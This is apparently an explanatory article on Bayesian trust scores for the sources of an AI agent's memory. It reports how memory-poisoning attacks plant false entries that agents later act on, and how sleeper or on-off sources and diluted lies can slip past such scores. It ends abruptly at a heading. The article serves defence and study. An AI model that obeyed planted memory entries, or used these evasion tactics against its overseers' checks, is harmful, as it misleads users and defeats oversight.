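# Bayesian trust scores for the sources of an AI agent's memory, and how well they resist poisoned entries

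## Agent memory, poisoned entries and the Beta-Binomial score

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search the web, edit files, run commands or send mail. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers add a memory, a store outside the model where the agent keeps notes. Each note is a memory entry and may hold a fact, a preference, an instruction or a record of a past task. The source of an entry is whatever the agent credits it to, such as a user, another agent, a tool, a website or a document. An entry's provenance is the record of where it came from and how it changed.

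In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or harmful entries into an AI agent's memory so that they influence later sessions. These entries can stay there long after the web page or message they came from is gone. One proposed defence counts each source's confirmations (entries that turned out right) and contradictions (entries that turned out wrong). A short formula from Bayesian statistics turns the two counts into a trust score, which is the estimated probability that the source's next entry is correct. The formula is simple and takes little compute. It is harder to say how far the score limits the influence of bad entries, partly because people mean different things when they claim that it does.

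### How an entry gets in and comes back out

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to speed up a slow query. The assistant reads in the project's README that the project uses a PostgreSQL database, and it saves this as a memory entry with the README as the source. Three weeks later, in a new session, another developer asks for a new table. The memory system retrieves the entry and adds it to the model's prompt along with the request, so the assistant writes the table in PostgreSQL's dialect without opening the README again.

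*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes agent memory as a cycle of retrieving, interacting and writing. Before each session, the system retrieves from the store left by the previous session. Afterwards, it updates the store from the full record of the session, including the text that tools returned. Anyone who can influence a tool's output therefore has some chance of influencing the memory.

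An agent can save an entry to memory without being explicitly told to. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways an entry can arise. First, text in the session may contain an explicit instruction to remember something. Second, the developer may have given the agent standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant. Third, the agent may summarise a long conversation into memory when its working context fills up or the session ends. Fourth, it may turn a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure. The agent stores exactly what the text dictates only in the first case. In the other three, the model judges what to keep, and Dash and colleagues found that models cannot reliably tell who supplied which part of a context that mixes several sources.

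GitHub (2026) runs a memory of this kind in Copilot, its coding assistant. In one of its examples, an agent learns how a repository handles database connections while fixing a security flaw. Each stored fact cites the lines of code that support it, and the agent checks those lines before using the fact. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it did not. GitHub's engineers also planted false memories in repositories, and in every test case the agents found the contradiction and corrected the entry. This is encouraging, but the planted citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, which is about the easiest kind of falsehood to catch.

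Where such a check exists, it is better evidence than any estimate of the source's general reliability, but often there is none. Copilot also stores user preferences, and according to GitHub's documentation, it relies only on its best judgment to decide whether a preference still applies. A trust score is meant for entries like these, which the agent cannot check when it needs them.

### Errors, stale entries and poison

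The database entry can be wrong for different reasons. The assistant may have made an honest error, such as misreading a configuration file that applies only to the test suite. The entry may be stale, true when the assistant wrote it but false now because the team moved to a different database in the spring. Or the entry may be poisoned, meaning somebody planted a sentence in a document the assistant was likely to read, naming a database server they control.

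An entry's age is a poor guide to which of these an agent is dealing with. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, the Cisco researcher Idan Habler warns that companies mistake an entry's permanence for accuracy, when a lasting instruction may equally be an outdated rule or a successful manipulation. Copilot deals with stale entries by deleting any that go unused for 28 days. This removes neglected notes but does little about a false note that keeps passing its checks, because each successful check and use can restart the 28-day period.

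A trust score counts honest errors, stale entries and poisoned entries all as contradictions, but it doesn't handle them equally well. Honest errors tend to arrive at a steady rate, which a score can estimate well. When a stale entry is contradicted, the score penalises a source that was right at the time. Attackers choose when to insert poisoned entries, so these need not arrive at a steady rate.

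Poisoned entries also last longer than an ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads and the model follows them as if they came from the user. An injection works only while the text is in the model's context. Dash and colleagues point out that a poisoned memory needs just one successful write, after which the agent's own retrieval presents the entry as prior knowledge. They tested this on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, with 3,240 cases in which a document, web page, email or tool output carried a planted instruction. On average across the attack types, the instruction reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Once there, it changed the agent's behaviour in a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type and then averaging gives an overall success rate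 of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Much of the gap arises because Hermes loads its stored memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw searches memory only when the agent decides to.

Yang and colleagues followed single poisoned observations over longer stretches, using 155 sequences of tasks and five memory systems. In the memory system A-MEM, the poison produced the attacker's behaviour in 25% of the sessions where it first appeared. The rate on any given later task was 21%, but because there were many later tasks, the behaviour appeared at least once in 46% of runs. Agents that retrieved the poisoned entry sometimes wrote new entries repeating its content, so deleting the original would not have removed the poison. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the rate per later task fell to about 5% or less in every system,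 and to zero in Letta. Even then, 45% of runs with the system Memora showed the behaviour at some point.

On 3 November, O'Flaherty (2026) reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that demonstrations of the technique came mainly from researchers and that attackers were not yet using it broadly. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August, adds that the high success rates came from idealized conditions. In February, however, Microsoft (2026) described 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that its researchers had found in 60 days of email traffic. The prompts were hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and told assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. Criminals have tried a similar technique. Expert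 Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 34 malicious software packages that planted altered versions of the project files from which coding assistants take their instructions.

The companies in Microsoft's finding tried to gain trust by asserting that they deserved it. Such a claim has no effect on a trust score that changes only when outcomes are recorded. This is a good reason to keep trust in a table of counts, outside the notes that the model reads.

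### A score from two counts

Let p be the README's reliability, the probability that an entry credited to it is correct. Nobody observes p. The agent observes outcomes: this entry held up, that one did not. A Beta distribution describes how plausible each value of p between 0 and 1 is in the light of such outcomes, and it needs two positive numbers, α (alpha) and β (beta). The height of its curve at p is proportional to

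p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

When α = β = 1, both exponents are zero and the curve is flat, so every reliability is equally plausible. Beta(1, 1) is a common prior, meaning the starting values used before there is any evidence about the source. A larger α shifts the curve towards 1, and a larger β shifts it towards 0.

Now suppose c confirmations and d contradictions come in. If the reliability is p, a sequence of outcomes like that has probability p^c × (1 − p)^d. (The binomial distribution, which supplies the other half of the method's name, multiplies this by the number of possible orders, a factor that does not involve p and so drops out.) Bayes' rule multiplies the prior curve by the probability of the evidence:

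p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) × p^c × (1 − p)^d = p^(α + c − 1) × (1 − p)^(β + d − 1)

The right-hand side is again a Beta curve, with α + c and β + d in place of α and β. The Beta-Binomial update therefore just adds the number of confirmations to α and the number of contradictions to β.

The trust score is the mean of the curve. Write B(α, β) for the area under p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). Averaging p over the curve raises the first exponent by one, so the mean is B(α + 1, β) / B(α, β), and a standard identity reduces this to

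mean = α / (α + β)

The same step taken twice gives the average of p², which is α(α + 1) / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)]. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves

variance = αβ / [(α + β)² × (α + β + 1)]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the plausible values of p spread around the score.

The README starts at Beta(1, 1), a score of 0.5. If eight of its entries then prove right and two prove wrong, the distribution becomes Beta(9, 3) and the score 9/12 = 0.75. The score is below the raw success rate of 0.8 because the prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The variance is 27 / (144 × 13), or about 0.0144, and the standard deviation is about 0.12. After ten observations, there is still a 12% chance that the README's true reliability is below 0.6.

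A score alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026), a study of agents that estimate their own reliability before they vote, illustrates this with Beta(2, 3) and Beta(20, 30), which both have a mean of 0.4. The standard deviation is 0.20 for the first and 0.07 for the second, and one further contradiction lowers the first mean much more than the second.

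| Counts | Score | Standard deviation | Chance that reliability exceeds 0.5 | Score after one more contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Beta(2, 3) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Beta(20, 30) | 0.40 | 0.07 | 8% | 0.39 |
| Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | 0.12 | 97% | 0.69 |

Each of Karge's agents votes only if the probability that its reliability exceeds a threshold is high enough. The fourth column gives a probability of this kind. A memory system can calculate it if it stores both counts, but not from the score alone.

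### Where the method comes from, and what it assumes

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a statistical method for rating strangers who trade online, at a time when sites such as eBay computed ratings by ad hoc rules. The method sets α to the amount of positive feedback plus one and β to the amount of negative feedback plus one, so seven good outcomes and one bad one give Beta(8, 2), which has an expected value of 0.8. Agent developers have since borrowed the idea, and the best-documented case is SuperLocalMemory, a memory system for AI agents.

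The derivation holds under three assumptions, and an agent's memory strains all of them.

The Beta-Binomial score assumes that a source's reliability is fixed. Karge states explicitly that the agents in that model never get better or worse at their task and only learn how good they already are. Because the update is plain addition, the order of events makes no difference, and eight confirmations followed by two contradictions give the same 0.75 as two contradictions followed by eight confirmations. This is correct for a source that never changes, but wrong for a README that nobody has maintained since the database migration. A sleeper source deliberately exploits this flaw by behaving well until it has earned trust and then supplying false entries. To handle changing behaviour, Jøsang and Ismail added a way of discounting old feedback.

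Events must be independent, given the source's reliability. If a colleague copies the README's database section into the project wiki, and the assistant counts the wiki's agreement as a new confirmation, one piece of information has raised α twice. Jøsang and Ismail stipulate that the same feedback cannot count more than once. They also stipulate that participants prove who they are and cannot change identity. A marketplace with registered accounts can at least try to enforce the identity rule, but an agent reading the open web mostly cannot.

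Finally, someone must observe the outcomes correctly. In Karge's model, every agent learns after each practice task whether it was right, and an eBay buyer can inspect the parcel. The coding assistant is worse placed, because it often can't tell from an entry alone whether the entry was false. A working database connection is decent evidence, but if the assistant only finds another note that agrees, it may be counting one false entry as support for another. Random mistakes in the checking do limited damage. If a check errs one time in ten, in either direction, a perfect source looks 90% reliable and a worthless one 10% reliable, so their ranking stays the same. The damage is not limited in this way when an attacker can influence the mistakes.

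In their paper, Jøsang and Ismail describe a fraud in which these assumptions failed together. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, some earned through honest sales and the rest by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, but nothing in the ratings had indicated fraud.

### Four meanings of "resists poisoning"

A developer who reports that a trust score resists poisoning may mean any of four things:

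- Bad sources end up with low scores.
- The agent does not come to hold false beliefs, because poisoned entries never reach the model or carry little weight when they do.
- The agent takes no harmful action.
- Honest sources keep their influence, so that the agent goes on learning from them.

Succeeding at one of these does not guarantee the others. In the running example, the planted document's score might fall to 0.2. If retrieval ranks entries only by their similarity to the request, that low score does not stop the false server address from reaching the model.

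An agent can also hold a false belief without acting on it harmfully. Yang and colleagues measured storage, retrieval and action separately in systems with no trust score. In Graphiti, which stores memories as a network of linked facts, some form of the poison got into memory in 98% of runs, was retrieved in 33% of later tasks and led to the attacker's behaviour in 8%. A tester who added a trust score to Graphiti and reported only that harmful actions were rare would credit the score with the effect of the storage design. When Yang and colleagues optimised the wording of the planted text against Letta, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72% of later tasks, but the share of those retrievals that ended in the attacker's behaviour rose from 24% to 64%.

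Published attack success rates need careful reading for the same reason. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the share of cases in which the planted instruction reaches memory, while Yang and colleagues use it to mean the share in which the agent obeys during the session where the poison first appears. The useful measure for judging a memory defence is the share of trials in which the planted entry goes on to produce the belief or action the attacker intended.

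Keeping honest sources usable is the easiest of the four to forget, because a system that rejects everything does perfectly on the other three. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection filters on poisoned and harmless examples. DataFilter caught 23% of the attacks and flagged 53% of the harmless examples. PromptArmor, which uses a much larger model as its judge, caught 68% and flagged 1%. Trust scores can also exclude honest sources when they are new. A source that starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior needs eight confirmations and no contradictions to reach 0.9, so an agent that used only sources at or above 0.9 would ignore every new one. An ignored source has few chances to collect confirmations, so an honest one may never reach the threshold.

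## Setting the prior, the weight of evidence and the rate of forgetting

A developer who adopts the Beta-Binomial update must still choose the counts a new source starts with, how much a contradiction weighs relative to a confirmation, and how fast old outcomes lose their influence. Together, these settings determine how much false material a trusted source can supply before the agent stops using it. For illustration, suppose the agent ignores any source whose score is below a blocking threshold t of 0.3.

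### What a new source starts with

A prior sets a source's starting score and how strongly that score resists new evidence. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of vehicles that share what their sensors detect, separates these by writing the prior as Beta(κμ, κ(1 − μ)), where μ is the starting score and κ is the amount of imaginary evidence behind it. Beta(1, 1) has μ = 0.5 and κ = 2. Beta(10, 10) has the same starting score but κ = 20, so the first contradiction lowers the score only to 0.48, compared with 0.33 under Beta(1, 1). Blocking a new source takes two contradictions under Beta(1, 1) and 14 under Beta(10, 10).

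If the developer has a record of how entries from similar new sources turned out, a sensible μ is the share that were right. κ should stay small unless those sources were all about equally reliable. Jøsang and Ismail pointed out that a dishonest trader can shed a bad record by changing names. An attacker who can register new domains or open new accounts can likewise start again from the prior each time, which is another reason to keep κ small. But a prior can also be too harsh. Under Beta(1, 4), a source starts at 0.2, already below the threshold, so the agent never uses it and never finds out whether it was any good.

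### How much a good record buys

Suppose the README from the running example earns G confirmations, and then somebody takes control of the file and fills it with false entries. A confirmation weighs 1 and a contradiction weighs w. After k contradictions the score is

(α₀ + G) / (α₀ + β₀ + G + wk)

where α₀ and β₀ are the prior's counts. Requiring this to be less than t and solving for k gives

k > ((α₀ + G)/t − (α₀ + β₀ + G)) / w

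With a Beta(1, 1) prior, 100 confirmations and t = 0.3, the right-hand side is (336.7 − 102)/w. At w = 1 that is 234.7, so the agent blocks the README at the 235th contradiction. At w = 3 it does so at the 79th. These counts include only the false entries that the agent catches, since an entry that nobody checks doesn't lower the README's score.

Each further confirmation adds (1/t − 1)/w to the number of contradictions the source can survive, which is 2.33 at t = 0.3 and w = 1. An attacker can build up this margin with true entries, which are easy to produce, and then use it to add false ones. Jøsang and Ismail anticipated this and described reputation as an asset that its owner can cash in through a fraudulent sale.

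A source needs one confirmation to offset each contradiction when the threshold is t = 0.5, and nine when it is t = 0.9. At the higher threshold, the sleeper source with 100 confirmations would lose trust after only 11 contradictions, but a threshold that high also shuts out every new source.

### Making contradictions weigh more

Tripling the weight of a contradiction cuts the sleeper's run from 235 to 79, but it also lowers the scores of honest sources. If a contradiction has weight w, a source that is right with probability p ends up, in the long run, with a score of p / (p + w(1 − p)). With w = 3, a source that is right 90% of the time scores 0.75, so the score no longer estimates the probability that the next entry is correct. Liu and colleagues object on similar grounds to making an overall score more sensitive, because that also penalises honest errors more heavily.

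It's also less of a bargain than it looks. Leave the prior aside and write c for confirmations and d for contradictions. The agent blocks the source when c/(c + wd) < t, and a little algebra turns this into

c/(c + d) < wt / (1 − t + wt)

The left-hand side is the plain success rate, and with w = 3 and t = 0.3 the right-hand side is 0.5625. Tripling the weight therefore has almost the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.5625 (78 contradictions instead of 79, because of the prior). A fixed extra weight on contradictions matters only where the agent uses the score's value itself, for instance by multiplying it by an entry's relevance.

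The storage company Storj faced this choice. It keeps customers' files on disks that independent operators run, audits each operator by asking for random pieces of data, and removes operators whose Beta score falls too low. In *Tuning audit scoring*, a thread on the company's forum, a member proposed changing the value of a failed audit from −1 to −20. Each failure would then take 9.5 from α and add 10.5 to β. A Storj engineer replied that the company would keep counting successes and failures equally, so that the score remained the chance that a random audit succeeds. Storj instead raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.96. Both changes remove operators at nearly the same level of data loss. Under the proposal, the score of an operator who had lost a share q of the data would settle at 1 − 10.5q, which reaches 0.6 when q is 3.8%. The new threshold corresponds to a loss of 4%.

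Weights are more useful when they vary with the outcome, because changing the threshold can't produce the same effect. Jøsang and Ismail suggested giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that a trader can't build a reputation out of negligible ones. A source in an agent's memory can similarly build trust out of trivial facts. If a hundred confirmations of such facts each weigh 0.1, the sleeper enters its bad phase with α = 11 and lasts for 25 contradictions at w = 1. The drawback is that an honest source with only trivial facts to offer needs 80 confirmations to reach a score of 0.9, instead of eight.

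The weight can also depend on the quality of the evidence. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service through which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they deal with. Cairn gives a rating a weight of 1 if it is based on direct use and 0.5 if it is based on inspection alone. Liu and colleagues reduce the weight to zero when the other vehicles' evidence is evenly balanced and raise it as that evidence becomes more one-sided. Weighting by quality seems right for memory as well, because a contradiction from the live configuration file is stronger evidence than one from another old note.

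### Forgetting old outcomes

None of this touches the main trouble with the sleeper, which is that old good behaviour keeps its full value for ever. A forgetting factor λ does. Before each new outcome is added, the agent multiplies both running counts by λ. The counts can then never total more than

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ)

which is 20 when λ = 0.95. A thousand confirmations are worth no more than 20. If the prior is left out, a fully trusted source that turns bad has a score of 0.95^k after k contradictions, and this drops below 0.3 at the 24th. (Keeping a Beta(1, 1) prior makes it the 25th.) Forgetting has cut the sleeper's run to about a tenth without giving contradictions any extra weight.

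Forgetting makes scores noisier. The score of an honest source that is right 90% of the time keeps varying around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, however long its record, whereas a score from a plain count of 1,000 outcomes would be within about 0.01 of 0.9. The forgetting factor also determines the highest score any source can reach, as Jøsang and Ismail noted. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the maximum is 0.955 at λ = 0.95 and 0.885 at λ = 0.85, so a developer who set λ to 0.85 and required a score of 0.9 would permanently exclude every source.

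The other drawback is quick rehabilitation, which is probably the worse one for security. A source whose score has fallen to zero climbs back to 1 − 0.95^k after k confirmations, so it passes 0.3 at the seventh. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021), which deals with networks of sensors and machines, uses a smaller forgetting factor for good behaviour than for bad, so that good behaviour fades faster. The table compares this with the simpler rules. Only its first two rows include a Beta(1, 1) prior.

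| Update rule | Contradictions to fall below 0.3 after 100 confirmations | Confirmations to rise above 0.3 after 100 contradictions | Long-run score of a source that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting, w = 1 | 235 | 43 | 0.90 |
| No forgetting, w = 3 | 79 | 129 | 0.75 |
| λ = 0.95, w = 1 | 24 | 7 | 0.90 |
| λ = 0.95, w = 3 | 12 | 17 | 0.75 |
| λ = 0.95 for confirmations, 0.99 for contradictions, w = 1 | 20 | 43 | 0.64 |

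With separate forgetting factors of 0.95 for confirmations and 0.99 for contradictions, a source needs 43 confirmations to regain trust instead of 7, but loses trust almost as fast as before. The honest source's score drops again, because in the long run these factors affect it in the same way as giving contradictions a weight of 5.

There is a limit to what any of these rows can do. Forgetting shrinks the credit that an attacker can save up, but it leaves the rate of exchange alone. Take a source that supplies two false entries for every true one, in strict rotation. At λ = 0.95 and w = 1 its score never falls below about 0.32, so the agent never blocks it. Only a higher threshold, or a heavier weight, deals with that. (A source that lies very rarely gets past all of them.)

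### Choosing the forgetting factor

Jøsang and Ismail advised setting the forgetting factor by how quickly the source is expected to change. In one of their examples, a trader receives 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. On the 0-to-1 scale used here, the trader's score ends at 0.5 with a plain count and at 0.14 with a factor of 0.9. The faster response is plainly better in this example, which assumes a single change that lasts.

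ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) gave the most careful later reply in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*. They complained that nobody had explained how to pick the factor. The best rule they found, from Buchegger and Le Boudec, was λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which behaviour stays the same, but it came without a method for estimating m. Under this rule, choosing a factor of 0.95 amounts to assuming that m is 20.

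ElSalamouny and colleagues then modelled a source that switches at random between hidden states, each with its own success rate, and derived a formula for the average squared error of the score. Their worked example had four states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. When the source was more likely to switch than to stay at each step, the error was smallest with almost no forgetting, because recent outcomes were little help in predicting the next one. For a source that never switched, the error was smallest with no forgetting. Forgetting reduced the error when switches were possible but infrequent. For very stable sources, the error depended sharply on the exact forgetting factor.

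This is a good guide to honest drift, such as a README that goes out of date every year or so, but a weaker guide to attack. A sleeper source switches when the stakes are high rather than at random, and the average error over a long run doesn't measure how many false entries the agent accepted in the days after the switch. An attacker who knows the factor can also choose m.

Storj's experience shows how serious the noise problem can be. With λ = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.6, the forum member's simulated scores swung between about 60% and 100%, and recovered from failures as fast as they had fallen. In the engineer's simulations, an operator who had lost 2% of the data, which Storj could tolerate, had a 1.6% chance of removal. An operator who had lost 5%, which Storj could not tolerate, had only a 4.3% chance, so removal was largely a matter of luck. With λ = 0.987 and a threshold of 0.89,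 the chances became 0% for the first operator and 80% for the second.

The engineer's revised plan in *Tuning audit scoring* has λ = 0.999, a threshold of 0.96 and starting counts of α = 1000 and β = 0. With these values, it takes about 40 failures in a row to remove an operator with a perfect score, up from about 10. In *satellite/reputation* (2022), Paul Cannon put them into Storj's code, saying the old calculation was too likely to disqualify operators unfairly "with extreme swings up and down".

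Copying these numbers into an agent's memory would be a mistake. Storj can tolerate a prior worth 1,000 successes because its threshold is so high. With a threshold of 0.3 and λ = 0.999, a fully trusted source could supply about 1,200 contradicted entries before the agent blocked it. Storj also has far more evidence. One operator on the forum counted 1,426 audits in a day, each with a clear result, whereas a README might produce ten checkable outcomes in a month. With so little evidence, a memory system needs a shorter history and has to accept noisier scores.

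### Letting a blocked source back in

If the agent blocks the README and discards whatever it reads there, no more outcomes come in and the counts stay the same. Even if the maintainers later fix the file, the score will never reflect the fix. Forgetting per outcome doesn't help, because there are no outcomes to trigger it.

Chard and colleagues measured something close to this in a simulation of agents that call on one another and then rate the answers. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were correct and has a maximum of 1. F1 was 1.00 when agents picked partners at random and 0.94 when they picked them with probability proportional to score. It fell to 0.07 under a hard filter, which allowed calls only to partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a minimum of evidence, because liars no longer received the calls that would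 have exposed them. An agent that nobody calls can't mislead anyone, so the low F1 doesn't mean that the filter let liars do harm, but the scores no longer indicated who was lying.

Decay over time is one way to let a distrusted source recover. Cairn's counts decay towards a Beta(1, 1) prior with a half-life of three days, whether or not new ratings arrive. A source with 20 fresh contradictions and no confirmations has a mean of 0.045, which rises above 0.3 after 12 days without new ratings. But decay also restores the scores of attackers. In the simulation, Cairn detected 95% of the agents that behaved well and then turned bad. Under score-weighted selection, a flagged agent received few calls while the evidence against it decayed, then gradually came back into use and had to be flagged again.

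Researchers have long known about this dilemma in reputation systems. *A Robust Reputation System for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* introduced fading both to let misbehaving nodes redeem themselves and to prevent the sudden exploitation of a good reputation. The table above shows how readily fading can make redemption too easy. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, describe attackers who alternate between good and bad behaviour as mounting on-off attacks. They looked for weaknesses in existing redemption schemes and proposed one meant to distinguish temporary errors from disguised malice, which they tested in a simulated wireless sensor network. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recommends comparing short-term with long-term behaviour to detect such cycles, and keeping the score's whole history. A memory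 system could keep two sets of counts per source, one with a low forgetting factor and one with a high one, and raise an alert when they diverge.

A better way to let a blocked memory source recover is to keep accepting some of its entries for checking but withhold them from the model. The agent then gets evidence about the source without the risk of using its entries. Checking takes extra work, and the agent should choose which entries to check, because an attacker could otherwise get back above 0.3 by submitting seven trivially true ones. The developer can also set a higher threshold for readmission than for blocking. If readmission requires a score of 0.8, a source at zero needs 32 confirmations at λ = 0.95.

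### The mean or a lower bound

So far the agent has acted on the mean, which doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A new source with three confirmations and no contradictions, Beta(4, 1), has the same mean, 0.8, as a long-known source with 79 confirmations and 19 contradictions, Beta(80, 20).

Beta(4, 1) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but a lower credible bound separates them. The 95% lower bound is the value that the source's reliability p exceeds with probability 0.95, given the evidence and the prior. For Beta(4, 1), the probability that p is below x is x⁴, so the bound is the fourth root of 0.05, or 0.47. For Beta(80, 20), it is 0.73.

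There are other measures of confidence. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* measures uncertainty as 2/(r + s + 2), where r and s are the amounts of positive and negative evidence. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (2016) describes confidence as the probability that the true reliability lies within some margin of the score. Cairn pulls the mean towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. It weights the mean by n/(n + 3), where n is the amount of evidence after decay.

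| Measure | New source, Beta(4, 1) | Long-known source, Beta(80, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 95% lower bound | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Cairn's adjusted score | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Uncertainty, 2/(r + s + 2) | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Chance that reliability is within 0.1 of the mean | 42% | 99% |

Cairn raises the score of a new source with one contradiction from 0.33 to 0.46, on the grounds that one bad rating is weak evidence. A lower bound would reduce the score instead. Cairn's adjustment is fairer to the source, but the lower bound is safer for the agent, so the bound suits decisions where acting on a false entry would do serious harm.

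Honest newcomers take longer to earn trust when the agent uses the lower bound on reliability instead of the mean. Starting from Beta(1, 1), an unbroken run of 8 confirmations raises the mean to 0.9, but the lower bound needs 28 to reach the same value. A source with no record has a lower bound of 0.05, so an agent that blocked every source with a lower bound below 0.3 would block every newcomer. For blocking, it makes more sense to use an upper bound and wait until the agent is 95% sure that the reliability is below 0.3. For a new source, that takes 8 contradictions in a row, compared with 2 when the agent uses the mean.

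The lower bound helps surprisingly little against a sleeper source. After 100 confirmations, there is enough evidence to keep the bound close to the mean. Without forgetting, it takes about 190 contradictions to bring the bound below 0.3, compared with 235 for the mean. Forgetting also limits how high the bound can rise. At λ = 0.95, even a source that has never been wrong can't get a lower bound above 0.87, so a developer who changes the forgetting factor has to set the threshold again.

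## Choosing what receives a score

If the assistant's note that the project uses PostgreSQL turns out to be false, the contradiction has to be added to some pair of counts, but the note has several possible sources. The assistant wrote it, using text that a file-reading tool retrieved from the README. The README may be wrong about the database and right about everything else. A developer can therefore attach the score to the writing agent, the channel, the document or website, or the document's record on a single topic. The choice affects how quickly evidence builds up and how easily an attacker can escape a bad score.

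### Four places to keep the counts

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) scores the agent that writes each entry. With every entry, the system stores the agent that created it, the protocol that agent used, the agent's trust score at the time, and a history of later changes. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete entries. These fields are easy to record, and evidence about each agent accumulates quickly because a handful of agents write everything. But none of the fields records which document the agent was reading. If an honest assistant copies a planted sentence from a web page and the sentence is later contradicted, the contradiction counts against the assistant, and the page can still mislead the next agent that reads it.

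Scoring the channel means keeping one score for everything that arrives by web search, another for email, and so on. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, assigns each channel a fixed trust level, which the wording of a message can lower but never raise, so an attacker can't gain trust by sounding confident. But this also penalizes honest sources that use a low-trust channel. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, accuracy on contradictory evidence fell from 100% to 54%. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports a similar problem with a label that only separates trusted from untrusted memories. The label lowered an untrusted memory's ranking score by 0.245 points, while similarity to the request could add at most 0.45, so the memory could not outrank even a moderately similar trusted one. Learning the channel's score from outcomes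 wouldn't solve this, because a single score for the web would still average a vendor's manual with a page that an attacker planted.

It is more natural to score the document or website. *MIRAGE* (2026), a defence for systems that write long answers from retrieved text, reads the domain name from each passage's web address and looks up a fixed weight between 0.20 and 0.90. If the address is missing, it records the domain as unknown. These weights don't change with a website's track record, but they would be reasonable starting scores for a Beta prior.

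Finally, a system can score a source separately on each topic. *General Context-Aware Data Matching and Merging Framework* (2018), a paper on combining databases, defines trust for each source, attribute and piece of knowledge. A source that is generally weak can then still prevail on the attributes it gets right. For example, a README might be trustworthy about the project's licence but not about its servers.

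The finer the unit, the longer it takes to gather evidence about it. Suppose a system can check ten entries a day, spread evenly over three writing agents, five channels and 30 documents, with four topics in each document. The last column of the table gives the time needed to collect eight outcomes for one unit, which is enough to raise its score from 0.5 to 0.9 if every check passes.

| What receives the score | What the system must record with each entry | Time to collect eight outcomes |
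|---|---|---|
| Writing agent | The agent's identity, from its login | 2.4 days |
| Channel | The tool or protocol that delivered the text | 4 days |
| Document or website | The file path or web address | 24 days |
| Document on one topic | The path or address and a topic label | 96 days |

Ordinary program code should fill in these fields, since a model that has just read an attacker's text may copy a false origin from it. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested memory scoring on agents that run on small devices. Planted entries succeeded about 80% of the time when the scores left out their origin, and never when the scores included it. Forged origins weakened that protection only gradually.

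It makes sense to record the finest unit even if the developer plans to score a coarser one, because the system can combine counts later but cannot separate them. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), a method for estimating the accuracy of web sources, starts from the finest units and merges those with too little data, but only if they share a feature, such as belonging to the same website. It also splits very large sources at random. A random split would not help with the problem described next, because each part would contain the same proportion of lies.

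### One lie in a hundred entries

Somebody who controls the README and wants the agent to use a false server address has no reason to falsify anything else. Let q be the share of the README's entries that are false, and suppose the agent checks them all. With w again the weight of a contradiction, the long-run score from the previous section becomes:

(1 − q) / ((1 − q) + wq)

With q = 0.01 and w = 1, the score is 0.99, which is correct in the sense that the README's next entry has a 99% chance of being true. But a single average treats the server address and the spelling of the project's name as equally important.

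A heavier weight on contradictions can't rescue the average. For the score to fall below a threshold t, the weight must satisfy

w > (1 − q)(1 − t) / (tq)

which for q = 0.01 and t = 0.3 is 0.99 × 0.7 / 0.003 = 231. At that weight, an honest source that makes mistakes in 5% of its entries scores 0.95 / (0.95 + 231 × 0.05), or about 0.08. The agent would block the honest source long before it blocked the liar. No weight or threshold can prevent this, since the honest source really does have the worse average.

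Longer observation doesn't help either. Suppose the README, starting from Beta(1, 1), has supplied five false entries about the database and nothing else. Its score is 1/7, or 0.14. After 100 correct entries about other matters, the score is 101/107, or 0.94, although every database entry was false. Liu and colleagues call this cross-object evidence dilution. They proved that unrelated evidence raises a pooled score whenever its success rate is above that score, and that the effect of the disputed evidence shrinks toward zero as unrelated evidence accumulates.

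### Vehicles that lie about one object

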